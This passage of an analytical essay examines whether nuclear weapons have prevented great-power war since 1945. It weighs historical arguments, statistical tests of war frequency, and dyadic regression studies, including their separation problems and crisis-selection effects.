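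Inspectors' loss of access in Iran matters more. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, object to judging the treaty by weapons that nobody built and propose judging it by whether it exposes countries that cheat. They count North Korea as a partial success because inspectors uncovered its violations and gave other governments grounds to act, although it eventually got the bomb. They count Iraq before 1991 as a failure because inspectors missed its secret programme. Researchers can check detections against records, which they cannot do for the number of bombs prevented.

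By that standard, the treaty is doing worse in Iran than it was before the strikes. If Iran never builds a bomb, defenders of the treaty, of sanctions and of the air strikes can all claim credit. Iran's leaders can say, as they always have, that they never intended to build one. Deciding between these claims would require good evidence about what Iran was doing at the bombed sites, and inspectors have not been able to collect any there since June 2025.

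## Nuclear arsenals and the absence of great-power war since 1945

Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty treat nuclear weapons as a danger that governments have contained. Many strategists believe the weapons have also prevented a third world war. Nobody can calculate what would have happened without them, as chemists could for the ozone layer, and no second set of great powers lived through the same decades without the bomb. Scholars have had to argue about the causes of the peace, look for unusual patterns in two centuries of wars, and read governments' records of their intentions.

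In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the absence of direct war between great powers since 1945 the "long peace". According to Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel's *After the Hemoclysm*, a working paper from about 2023, Gaddis described an unmatched build-up of arms, devastating limited wars and intractable ideological rivalries during this period. He was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war for forty years, despite provocations that would probably have led to one in earlier times. The long peace has now lasted 81 years, but only if China was not yet a great power when its army fought the American army in Korea from 1950 to 1953.

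### The argument for deterrence

The case for crediting nuclear weapons with this peace assumes that leaders start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose. If a country's nuclear weapons can survive a surprise attack, it can destroy the attacker's cities in return, and no conquest would be worth that. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz added that leaders can hardly misjudge this destruction. Governments have often gone to war because they overrated their armies or expected a short campaign, as many did in 1914, but leaders need no military expertise to foresee that they would lose their capital. Because a conventional war between nuclear powers could turn nuclear, their leaders have reason to avoid fighting each other at all.

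This explains why nuclear powers would be careful with one another. Anyone who credits the weapons with the peace must also show that at least one quarrel of the past 81 years would have led to a great-power war without them. Gaddis's remark about earlier times is a claim about this baseline risk, and most of the disagreement is about how high the risk was.

Neither scholar gave the weapons all the credit. Gaddis listed other causes, such as the satellites that let each side watch the other. Waltz had argued in 1979 that a world with two dominant powers, which political scientists call bipolar, is more stable than one with several. Fearon quotes Waltz's view that the United States and the Soviet Union would have far surpassed everyone else in military strength even if nobody had split the atom. Bipolarity is therefore a confounder, and it began at almost the same time as the nuclear age.

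### Great-power war and nuclear war

The world's nuclear arsenals could have prevented a great-power war since 1945, but they cannot be credited with preventing nuclear war, as they often are, because without them the risk of one would have been zero or close to it. Some risk might have remained because a country could still have built the weapons during a war, as the United States did during the Second World War.

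If the Soviet Union was going to have nuclear weapons anyway, an American arsenal may have prevented a Soviet nuclear attack, and a Soviet arsenal may have prevented an American one. That gives each side a reason to match the other, but it does not show that the world is safer because both have the weapons. Together, the arsenals created a risk of nuclear war that would not otherwise have existed, so their net benefit is whatever they did to prevent other wars minus that risk.

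### Were the weapons redundant?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the postwar world "might well have turned out much the same" without nuclear weapons. He named four other deterrents to a world war: the memory of the last one, the superpowers' satisfaction with what they had gained from it, the nature of Soviet ideology, and the fear that any clash would grow into another huge conventional war. Mueller shared the deterrence theorists' assumption that governments fight only when they expect to gain, but he thought the expected losses from a conventional war on the scale of 1939–45 were already enough to deter them. He accepted that nuclear weapons may have made escalation somewhat less likely but considered the effect redundant.

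In a book published the next year, Mueller described a longer process, which Fearon calls "Hollandization". Advanced industrial countries had gradually lost interest in war, as the Dutch did after their time as a great power. Fearon pointed out that neither nuclear weapons nor Hollandization varied much before 1945, so there is no earlier group of great powers that had one without the other. Researchers have since compared pairs of nuclear-armed states with other pairs, but nearly all of those states also existed in the postwar period Mueller was describing.

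Fearon also noticed a gap in Mueller's argument. Showing that Hollandization mattered more than the bomb required two counterfactuals, and Mueller gave only one, a postwar world without nuclear weapons that stayed at peace. He did not describe a world in which the great powers had nuclear weapons but were as warlike as their predecessors, or explain why the weapons might have failed to restrain them.

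Memory is the weakest of Mueller's four causes. Europeans remembered the First World War vividly, but the Second began only 21 years after it ended. Contentment and the fear of another long conventional war are harder to dismiss. If those two causes and nuclear weapons would each have kept the peace alone, the peace was overdetermined. The weapons could still be valuable as insurance, because the other causes may not last. For example, few people who remember the Second World War are still alive.

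### Does the threat to destroy cities deter?

In *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Ward Wilson went further than Mueller, arguing that deterrence theory depends on an unexamined belief that threatening cities gives decisive leverage. He wrote that destroying a city has almost never led a country to surrender. Catholic troops burned Magdeburg in 1631, but the Thirty Years War went on for another 17 years. Allied bombing killed an estimated 570,000 people in Germany, but economic production there rose until August 1944. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in 1945 before Hiroshima, and Japan kept fighting. Wilson attributed Japan's eventual surrender mainly to the Soviet declaration of war, a view that some historians share and others reject.

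He also compared nuclear threats to terrorism, which tries to coerce governments by killing civilians. The political scientist Max Abrahms studied 28 terrorist groups and found that they achieved their policy goals only 7% of the time, and that groups attacking mainly civilians never did.

Wilson's criticism of deterrence's track record applies most directly to the long peace. He joked that the garlic around his neck must have prevented vampire attacks, since no vampire had attacked him. He argued that to know deterrence worked, we would need to know that an opponent had fully intended to attack and held back because of the threat. Long quiet periods also followed the Thirty Years War and the Napoleonic Wars, and historians attributed them to exhaustion. In the early 1920s several powers could have attacked each other's cities with chemical weapons, yet nobody credits those weapons with the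 peace of that time. Wilson thought the successes of deterrence were speculative but some of its failures were plain, because Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982.

Culp's 2012 reply, *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"*, objected that Wilson had confused surrender with restraint. A government that has been fighting for years has already suffered many of the war's losses and has strong reasons to continue, while one deciding whether to start a war can still avoid those losses entirely. The bombing of Hamburg is therefore weak evidence of whether Hitler would have invaded Poland if he had expected to lose Berlin within the hour. Abrahms's study has the same limitation, since it measured how governments responded to attacks, whereas deterrence depends on how they respond to threats.

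Culp also rejected Wilson's standard of proof. If leaders know that an attack would mean nuclear retaliation, they may never intend to attack, and historians will find no abandoned plan. He proposed asking whether the threat removed an attack from a government's list of options or made the government less likely to choose it. As for the failures of deterrence, he doubted that anyone in Argentina thought Britain would use nuclear weapons over the Falklands. He also noted speculation, which nobody has established, that Egypt and Syria limited their aims in 1973 because they feared Israel's arsenal.

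Culp is right about surrender, and about the proof that Wilson demanded. If deterrence worked well, abandoned attacks would be rare, so their absence from the record counts little against it. But we would also expect their absence if neither side ever wanted a war, in which case there was little to deter. Wilson conceded more than he seems to have realised when he accepted that the large arsenals made both sides cautious. He took the caution only as evidence that the weapons were dangerous, but it is also the effect that defenders of deterrence say prevented a war between the superpowers. Their claim doesn't depend on the weapons being militarily useful.

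### A model in which nothing changed

Statisticians have tried to avoid arguing about causes by asking whether wars since 1945 look different from earlier ones. If they do not, there may be no change to explain. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this using the Correlates of War project's list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

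Clauset's model came from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who studied the statistics of war in the mid-twentieth century. It assumes that wars start at random at a constant average rate, so a recent war makes the next one neither more nor less likely. On average, a new war has started every 1.91 years. The model also assumes that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x raised to the power −α. Clauset estimated α at about 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 deaths. In that range, about 30% of the wars that reach a given size also reach ten times that size.

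Large wars are less common than small ones under such a law, but not vanishingly rare, and a few of them account for most of the deaths. Clauset illustrated this with human heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of them would pass many short people in a row and might wrongly conclude that giants no longer existed.

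Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, he simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, so a minor war of the 1850s might get the death toll of the Second World War. Of these histories, 62% had a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. The long peace would therefore be quite ordinary if the risk of war never changed.

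That 62% includes quiet stretches anywhere in the record, but nuclear weapons give us a reason, independent of the war data, to look at the years after 1945. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 is about 10%. That is above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, though much more suggestive than 62%. Starting the count in 1940 also makes the long peace look slightly more unusual, because it leaves out the Second World War, which began in 1939.

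Clauset then asked how long the pattern would have to continue to become statistically significant. With a large war every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years from 2003. With no large wars, it would have taken a few decades less, but Spagat and colleagues judge that the war in Ukraine has almost certainly killed enough soldiers to rank among the largest quarter of wars since 1800.

Clauset wrote that his test could rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one, and he attributed the long wait to the small number of large wars. He also suggested that more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia might have offset a decline in Europe. Most of the 95 wars did not involve two great powers, so nuclear deterrence could have worked perfectly between the superpowers while leaving most of the list unchanged.

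### Why other statisticians found a decline

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same list of wars and reached a different answer. They looked for a change-point, the year at which splitting the record in two best explains the data. Previous work had concentrated on the very largest wars, but their method uses the sizes of all of them, which gives it far more data. They found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950. The group had earlier put it in 1965, according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where Nygård worked. Hjort said in Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

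The date of a break in the record of wars matters because different causes predict different dates. A break in 1950 would fit nuclear deterrence well, since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. It would fit the explanation given by Spagat and colleagues equally well. They argue that both sides learned from the Korean War how dangerous it was to try to change the existing division of territory, and how to keep a war limited. A break in the 1960s or 1970s would fit either explanation less well. Mathematicians at the University of York found changes in the 1830s, long before nuclear weapons, and over roughly the past 30 years. They thought the recent change might be due to peacekeeping.

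van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, studied 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. For each possible turning point, he calculated the probability that large wars had become a smaller share of all wars afterwards. Using the number of battle deaths, that probability averaged at most 37% across wars of different sizes, so he found no convincing evidence of a decline. He then divided each war's deaths by the world's population at the time. The probability rose above 66%, which he treats as the threshold for calling a decline likely, and 1947 was the most likely turning point.

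Dividing by population makes such a difference because the world's population is now several times larger than in the nineteenth century, so a war must kill several times as many soldiers to count as equally severe. This is a sensible way to measure a person's risk of dying in battle. Clauset objected that, as a model of how wars start and grow, it implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. His objection is persuasive for judging deterrence, because a larger world population does not obviously make two governments more likely to fight each other.

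Estimates of whether war has declined also depend on which wars are counted. Spagat and colleagues criticised the Correlates of War list for leaving out nineteenth-century wars unless Britain or France recognised both sides as states. As a result, the list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look calmer than it was. Spagat and colleagues used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, with 203 up to 1950 and 49 afterwards. The earlier rate would have produced about 82 wars after 1950, and the chance of so few under an unchanged rate is less than 1 in 10,000.

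The evidence of a slowdown weakens as the wars get larger. After 1950 there were 28 wars above the median size of 4,178 soldiers killed. The earlier rate predicted about 40, and the chance of so few at that rate is slightly over 3%. For the largest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown in the raw numbers, but they showed that their test would probably miss a moderate one among wars that rare. Clauset's failure to find a change is therefore compatible with their finding one. War in general has probably become less frequent, but the data cannot settle whether the same is true of the enormous wars that nuclear weapons supposedly prevent. Some of the fall in battle deaths is also due to military doctors saving many soldiers who would once have died, rather than to deterrence.

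### What 81 years are worth

Clauset's model gives a baseline for the largest wars. It implies one war on the scale of the Second World War, with at least 16.6 million battle deaths, about every 161 years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, the chance of 81 years without such a war is e^(−81/161), or about 60%. If deterrence were perfect, the chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.605, or 1.65, which is the most these 81 years can count in favor of deterrence on this baseline. (Clauset also gives the risk as 43% per century, which brings the ratio down to 1.58.)

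Suppose someone initially gave a one in three chance that nuclear weapons deter great-power war perfectly, and otherwise believed that they have no effect. The absence of such a war since 1945 should raise that probability to about 45%. Even if deterrence was perfect, the probability that a great-power war would have broken out without the weapons is only about 40%. If the peace continues, the likelihood ratio favoring perfect deterrence over no effect would not reach 2 until 2057, or 20 until the 2420s.

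This result depends heavily on the baseline, which comes from a record containing only one war of that size. Clauset's estimate also uses the years after 1945, so if deterrence worked, the estimate is too low for a world without the bomb. The next table repeats the calculation with other baselines. Its last column assumes that deterrence was perfect and that nothing else changed in 1945.

| Average time between wars without the weapons | Chance of 81 years without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of necessity |
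|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 85% | 1.18 | 15% |
| 161 years | 60% | 1.65 | 40% |
| 100 years | 44% | 2.2 | 56% |
| 50 years | 20% | 5.1 | 80% |
| 19 years | 1.4% | 71 | 99% |

The last row uses a different count. Great powers fought each other in at least seven wars between 1815 and 1945, from the Crimean War to the Second World War, or about one every 19 years. Most were much smaller than the Second World War, but deterrence is supposed to prevent those as well. At that rate, 81 years without a great-power war would be very surprising. Even if the fighting between American and Chinese forces in Korea counts as one, the chance of at most one such war in that time is only about 7%.

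These percentages are probably too low, because they assume that wars happen independently of one another. Four of the seven wars began between 1853 and 1870, and the European great powers then went 43 years without fighting each other. Coulson (2022), in *On (the Likelihood of) War*, a rough working paper on 3,708 conflicts since 1400, also found that outbreaks of war bunch together more than chance would produce. This bunching makes the gaps between clusters of wars longer. Even so, great powers probably became less inclined to fight each other after 1945. But the nuclear arsenals, bipolarity, America's permanent alliances, and the defeat and occupation of Germany and Japan all date from the same few years, so no calculation based on the dates of wars can separate their effects.

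### What the archives add

Records of what governments wanted could change the baseline estimate directly. The risk is far higher than one war in 161 years if Soviet leaders were preparing to invade Western Europe and held back for fear of the bomb, and lower if they never wanted to invade. Wilson wrote that both sides had contingency plans, but that he knew of no evidence that either had decided on an aggressive war and then given it up because of the nuclear threat. War plans of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact that became public after the Cold War, including a Czechoslovak one from 1964, had its armies advancing deep into Western Europe, but only in response to an expected NATO attack.

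These findings favor Mueller, but less than they first seem to. Soviet officials wrote those plans when nuclear weapons already existed, so their lack of interest in an unprovoked attack may itself be an effect of deterrence. According to the international relations scholar Christoph Bluth, whom Culp cites, the prospect of nuclear retaliation, together with Stalin's death in 1953, led Soviet leaders to abandon Lenin's teaching that war with the capitalist powers was inevitable and to make avoiding a global war their main aim. This is the best kind of evidence for deterrence, because it concerns the reasoning of the people supposedly deterred. But Stalin's death is a confounder, and leaders who had private reasons for wanting peace might have used the bomb as a convenient argument for changing the doctrine.

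American records show that officials in the early Cold War discussed a preventive war against the Soviet Union. They did not start one even before August 1949, while the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with. Something other than fear of nuclear retaliation restrained them in those years, perhaps the size of the Soviet army or simple reluctance to start another war, and it may have continued to restrain them later. Historians whose work Spagat and colleagues review found that around the time of the Korean War, many American policymakers went from thinking a nuclear war was winnable to accepting coexistence. That is roughly what deterrence theory predicts as the Soviet arsenal grew.

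Crises are weaker evidence of a high baseline than they look. Culp lists Berlin in 1959 and Cuba in 1962 among the times when American leaders feared a nuclear conflict, but not every such crisis can be counted as a war that the weapons averted. The Cuban crisis was about nuclear missiles, so it would not have happened without nuclear weapons. The archives make the bottom row of the table hard to defend as a description of Soviet intentions, but they do not rule out the rows above it, so very different baselines remain possible.

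### Subtracting the risk of nuclear war

Suppose nuclear weapons deserve full credit and eliminated a risk of one war on the scale of the Second World War every 161 years. That war killed an estimated 50 to 70 million people, and a nuclear war could kill far more. Culp mentions a contemporary estimate that the American war plan of the early 1960s would have killed 54% of the Soviet population, or over 100 million people, before counting any Soviet retaliation. If a nuclear war killed ten times as many people as the Second World War, one such war every 1,610 years, a risk of about 0.06% a year, would cancel the whole benefit of deterrence.

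The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot show that the risk has been below the break-even level of about 0.06% a year, at which the expected harm from nuclear weapons equals the harm they prevent. By the rule of three, 81 years without a nuclear war are compatible with a risk of up to 3.7% a year, about 60 times as high. Assuming that world wars would be more frequent without the weapons raises the break-even risk, but not by enough to change this. If the weapons prevented a world war every 50 years, the break-even risk would be 0.2% a year. With a risk of 1% a year, five times as high, there would still be a 44% chance of no nuclear war in 81 years.

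## Comparing nuclear-armed and other pairs of states

Statistics on the long peace track the whole world over time, so they mix the effect of nuclear weapons with the effects of everything else that changed around 1945. Comparing pairs of states avoids part of that problem. Since 1949, both states in some pairs, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, have had nuclear weapons, while in most pairs only one state or neither has had them. If the weapons deter war, pairs in which both states have them should fight less than other pairs in the same years.

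Researchers usually treat each pair of states in each year as one observation, called a pair-year. India and Pakistan in 1971 are one observation, and Tanzania and Turkey in 1971 are another. For each pair-year, researchers record whether the two states fought, how many had nuclear weapons, and other features such as distance, alliances and military strength. A regression then estimates how much the chance of war differs when both states have nuclear weapons, holding the other recorded features constant.

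This design produces enormous datasets. *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, an online textbook chapter, notes that two centuries of yearly world totals give about 200 data points, whereas pairs of states (dyads) over the same period give more than 1.8 million. It also warns that the design leaves researchers a great deal of freedom in choosing what to test and how to measure it. The size of these datasets is also misleading because hardly any of the observations are wars and only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons.

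### Where 2.7 million came from

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars become more likely when only one does. It also found that pairs of nuclear-armed states took more risks in smaller disputes. This fits the stability–instability paradox, a Cold War idea that two states afraid to fight a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a limited one.

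Bell and Miller (2015) repeated Rauchhaus's analysis in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. They wrote that earlier work implied nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. In a blog post about the replication, they said they had reproduced Rauchhaus's results from his data and code and found a computational error that overstated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. With methods they considered more appropriate, nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

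The figure was implausible. Other pairs in Rauchhaus's data fought about one war in every 7,300 pair-years, so a risk 2.7 million times lower would mean one war in about 20 billion pair-years. At that rate, the 36 pairs formed by today's nine nuclear states would fight one war about every 550 million years.

Regressions can produce numbers like this when one group contains no wars at all, as an invented table shows.

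| | Pair-years | Wars | Wars per pair-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other pairs | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Nuclear pairs | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The usual method, logistic regression, estimates the effect as the one that makes the observed data most probable. If nuclear weapons made no difference, the nuclear pairs would have had a 13.5% chance of going 1,000 pair-years without a war. If the weapons cut the risk tenfold, the chance would be 82%, and if they cut it a thousandfold, 99.8%. A larger effect always fits better, so no finite estimate is best. The software still reports a finite number because it stops when further improvement becomes negligible, so that number depends on the stopping rule.

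Statisticians call this problem separation. Rainey (2017), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, notes that political scientists often encounter it when studying rare events. Separation also makes the estimate extremely sensitive to single cases. One war among the nuclear pairs in the table would change the estimate to a halving of the risk, and two would change it to no effect.

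### What the real counts can support

The counts in Rauchhaus's data are even sparser. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) reports no wars in 805 pair-years for nuclear pairs and 62 wars in 454,814 pair-years for other pairs. If nuclear pairs went to war at the same rate as other pairs, they would be expected to fight 0.11 wars over those 805 pair-years and would have about a 90% chance of fighting none. The likelihood ratio favoring perfect deterrence over no effect is therefore only 1.12. By the rule of three, the record is also compatible with nuclear pairs having a war risk up to 27 times that of other pairs.

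Testing such data for statistical significance is also difficult. Rainey (2023), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, shows that the Wald test, which most researchers report, can never detect an effect when separation occurs. The test compares the estimate with its margin of error, and under separation the margin grows faster than the estimate. In Rainey's example, an imaginary treatment perfectly predicts 500 successes and 500 failures, yet standard software reports a p-value of 0.998, which would normally mean there is no evidence of an effect. He recommends a likelihood ratio test instead, which compares how well the data fit with and without the effect. Applied to the raw nuclear counts, that test gives a p-value of about 0.64, far above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Even perfect deterrence would have produced this result, because nuclear pairs could not have fought fewer than zero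 wars.

A common correction for separation, developed by the statistician David Firth, can make the estimate worse. In the simplest case, it amounts to adding half an observation to every cell of the table. The nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 pair-years, which is about 4.5 times the rate of the other pairs (Beiser-McGrath, working from rounded rates, says six). A record with no wars now appears to show that nuclear weapons cause war. Beiser-McGrath prefers a method that starts from the assumption that small effects in either direction are equally plausible. Its estimate at least still associates nuclear weapons with fewer wars, but with so few wars in the data, the size of the estimate comes mostly from the assumption. Rainey lists Bell and Miller among researchers who used a similar corrected estimator, so their result also depends partly on the correction.

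The rate for other pairs is also a poor baseline, because most of them are far apart and have nothing to fight about. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) scored conflict between pairs of states from 0 to 6 by hostility and battle deaths, using data on 167 countries from 1954 to 2010. The average score was 0.01 for pairs without nuclear weapons, 0.04 for pairs in which one state had them, and 0.25 for pairs in which both did. Of the 44 nuclear-armed pairs, 25 never clashed, while India and Pakistan averaged 3.54. Bailo and Goldsmith asked whether anyone should make a prediction for a nuclear-armed Botswana and Costa Rica, because a regression on all pairs gives those two countries the same weight as India and Pakistan.

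Suppose that without the bomb, nuclear pairs would have fought wars at ten times the ordinary rate. The chance of no war in the 805 pair-years would then have been 33%, and the probability of necessity, assuming perfect deterrence, would be 67%. It would be about 94% at 25 times the ordinary rate and 10% at the ordinary rate.

### Smaller disputes

Disputes below the level of war are much more common than wars, so they give researchers more data. Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were no more likely than other pairs to have such disputes, after accounting for each pair's history before both states had nuclear weapons. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons did have them more often. This pattern fitted better with the idea that a new nuclear power takes an interest in more of the world and so gets into disputes with countries it had not fought before. Bell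 and Miller did not think these states were using their weapons as protection while they attacked stronger opponents.

Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, found that this result depended heavily on Bell and Miller's choices to include every pair of states and to pool them in one regression, which treats pairs as interchangeable after allowing for the recorded differences. When Suh used other methods to account for differences between pairs, the evidence that the bomb makes its owners more aggressive weakened. But he found robust evidence that nuclear-armed states were less likely to be the target of a military dispute. This is probably the best statistical evidence for deterrence in these studies, although it concerns disputes in general and does not show that any of them would have become a major war.

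The comparison also depends on which conflicts are counted. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight each other through third parties. When they included a measure of it, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were significantly more likely to fight in this way. If that is right, some of the fighting that nuclear weapons seem to prevent may have moved to other countries.

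### Kargil in 1999 and the fighting of May 2025

Whether two nuclear states have ever fought a war depends on how researchers classify the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil, and India fought for weeks to drive them back. Bailo and Goldsmith cite the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which puts the deaths above 1,000, the usual threshold for a war. But the game theorist Robert Powell used Kargil as an example of low-level conflict, because India held back much of its strength.

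Rauchhaus's data contain no war between nuclear states, which means Kargil is not counted as one. Counting it would give the nuclear pairs one war in 805 pair-years, about nine times the rate of other pairs. Neither rate is very reliable, because even at the ordinary rate there was only about a 10% chance that the nuclear pairs would fight at least one war.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought again for four days. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone strikes until they agreed a ceasefire on 10 May. The two governments acknowledged far fewer than 1,000 deaths, the usual threshold for a war. A study that uses that threshold would therefore record no war between these two nuclear states in 2025, just as it would for Britain and France, which did not fight at all.

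When India and Pakistan fought in 1999, India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, but in 2025 it struck Pakistan's Punjab province, well outside Kashmir. Pakistan's nuclear arsenal did not deter that attack on its heartland. It may have helped keep the attack short, but foreign pressure and India's limited aims could also explain that. Both governments had an interest in presenting the ceasefire as their own success.

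### An artificial India and Pakistan

Bailo and Goldsmith constructed a comparison for India and Pakistan because they thought neither the whole world nor any single pair of states was a fair one. Their method, synthetic control, combines several real cases, weighted so that the combination resembles the case of interest before some change. After the change, the combination serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the change.

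The change studied here was the second state in a pair acquiring a nuclear deterrent. Bailo and Goldsmith date this to 1990 for India and Pakistan, 1988 for China and India, and 2006 for North Korea and the United States. For each pair, they assembled 17 to 27 other pairs with a similar level of earlier conflict, leaving out any in which both states had nuclear weapons. A program then used 21 characteristics, such as distance, trade, alliances and military strength, to find the mixture of these other pairs that best tracked the real pair's conflict score up to the year of acquisition.

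The artificial India–Pakistan pair combined Egypt and Israel (56.5%), Greece and Turkey (32.4%), Nicaragua and Costa Rica (10.6%), and a very small share of Chile and Argentina. Its level of conflict followed that of the real pair reasonably well until 1990. After that, conflict between the real India and Pakistan jumped while conflict in the artificial pair hardly changed, as the stability–instability paradox predicts.

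The other two pairs did not fit the paradox. Conflict between China and India stayed close to zero after 1988, as it did in their mixture. North Korea and the United States clashed less after 2006 than their mixture did, although the data cover only four years after the change. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested a narrower version of the theory, based on Powell's work, in which the paradox appears only where the weaker state cares more about the dispute. They judged that Pakistan cared more than India about Kashmir, and that North Korea cared more than the United States about North Korea's survival, but only Pakistan behaved as predicted.

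Even the result for India and Pakistan is open to doubt. Bailo and Goldsmith mention that the insurgency in Kashmir began in 1987, three years before the date they use, and it could have increased conflict even without nuclear weapons. Also, more than half of the mixture comes from Egypt and Israel, which had signed a peace treaty in 1979, so conflict in the mixture could have stayed low in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

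The scoring also exaggerates the jump. Any war with at least 1,000 deaths gets the same score for deaths, so Kargil counts as much as the far deadlier wars of 1965 and 1971. Because Bailo and Goldsmith averaged scores over five years, and Kargil followed several years of clashes, the period around 1999 scores as more violent than the periods of those two wars. This is a serious defect in a test of deterrence, because its supporters mainly claim that it prevents the largest wars.

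### What more data would not fix

Bell and Miller pointed out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other. Most of them are far apart, some, such as Britain and France, are allies, and a conventional war between great powers would be extremely costly. These factors make deterrence look more effective than it is. Rivalry makes it look less effective, because governments often build nuclear weapons when they already have a dangerous enemy. India and Pakistan fought in 1965 and 1971, before either had a nuclear arsenal, and without one they would probably have remained more prone to war than most pairs.

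A regression can adjust for distance or alliances if the data include enough similar pairs in which at most one state has nuclear weapons. No such pair is similar to the United States and the Soviet Union, so the regression has to extrapolate from pairs such as Greece and Turkey, and its estimate depends on the form of the equation.

The number of independent cases is also much smaller than the number of pair-years. All 44 nuclear pairs come from ten countries' decisions to build the bomb, and a pair that is at peace one year is usually at peace the next. Even if every pair-year were independent, showing that nuclear pairs go to war at less than the ordinary rate would take about 22,000 pair-years without a war, or about 600 years for today's 36 pairs. A higher baseline rate would reduce that time, but researchers disagree about what the baseline should be.

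### Deciding which crises deterrence settled

Some researchers have studied crises instead, asking whether a threat made an attacker back down. This requires evidence of what the attacker intended, which historians often dispute, even for a single crisis. Bailo and Goldsmith contrast two explanations of why India did not cross the Line of Control in 1999. S. Paul Kapur relied on India's army chief, who said the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly thought world opinion could not have restrained a government facing an angry public and an election, and inferred that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason. Russell Leng found no solid evidence for either explanation.

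In the 1980s Paul Huth and Bruce Russett tried to count deterrence successes across many crises. They studied extended immediate deterrence, their term for cases in which one state threatens another and a third commits itself to defending the threatened state. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) recounts that they found 58 such crises and judged that deterrence had succeeded in 34, or nearly 60%. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same evidence and accepted only ten cases as genuine deterrence encounters, with at most two successes.

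Both teams defined deterrence as successful when a state that was considering an attack held back because the defender had persuaded it that the consequences would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how to establish that a state had intended to attack.

Huth and Russett relied on behavior, counting a case if at least one leading political or military figure in the challenging state was recommending or considering force and this left a visible trace in official statements or actions. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many reasons, including bluff. They wanted several kinds of historical evidence, read in context, and discarded most of the cases because they saw too little sign that one side or the other seriously intended to fight.

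Huth and Russett's reply, *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990), blamed much of the dispute on confusion over concepts and definitions. According to Fearon, they argued that judging intentions properly would require rules that apply in the same way to every case and do not depend on how each crisis ended, and that Lebow and Stein had not supplied any. This is a strong objection, because hindsight makes it easy to decide that a government that did not attack never meant to. But Huth and Russett's own rule favors deterrence, because it could count a peaceful outcome as a success when a general had recommended an attack that the cabinet would never have approved.

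Lebow and Stein's standard is so demanding that they found only one robust success, an American warning that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett replied that even this case did not qualify, because the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to fight.

Fearon argued that both teams had overlooked a selection effect. Governments choose whether to start a crisis, and they are less likely to start one if they expect the defender to fight. Suppose ten opportunists, who would back down if they met resistance, and ten determined attackers are each considering a challenge. If the defender looks weak, all twenty make threats. When the defender then mobilizes, the ten opportunists withdraw and the other ten attack, so the defender's threats succeed in 50% of crises. If the defender looks strong from the start, only the ten determined attackers make threats,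 and perhaps two of them back down, for a success rate of 20%. The strong defender has faced half as many crises and suffered eight attacks instead of ten, but its threats appear less effective.

Two of Fearon's cases show the pattern. In 1914 Austria expected Serbia to resist its ultimatum, so Serbia's mobilization, though credible, changed nothing. In the Venezuelan debt dispute of 1903, Germany had not expected the United States to object to its use of gunboats. When a large American fleet gathered in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that President Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war.

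Lebow and Stein discarded the cases in which threats were least credible, which would have left them mainly with determined attackers, and so with failures of deterrence. Their low success rate is therefore weak evidence that deterrence seldom works. Huth and Russett's higher rate is no better a measure of what deterrence achieves, because neither list can include the crises that a strong defender prevented from starting.

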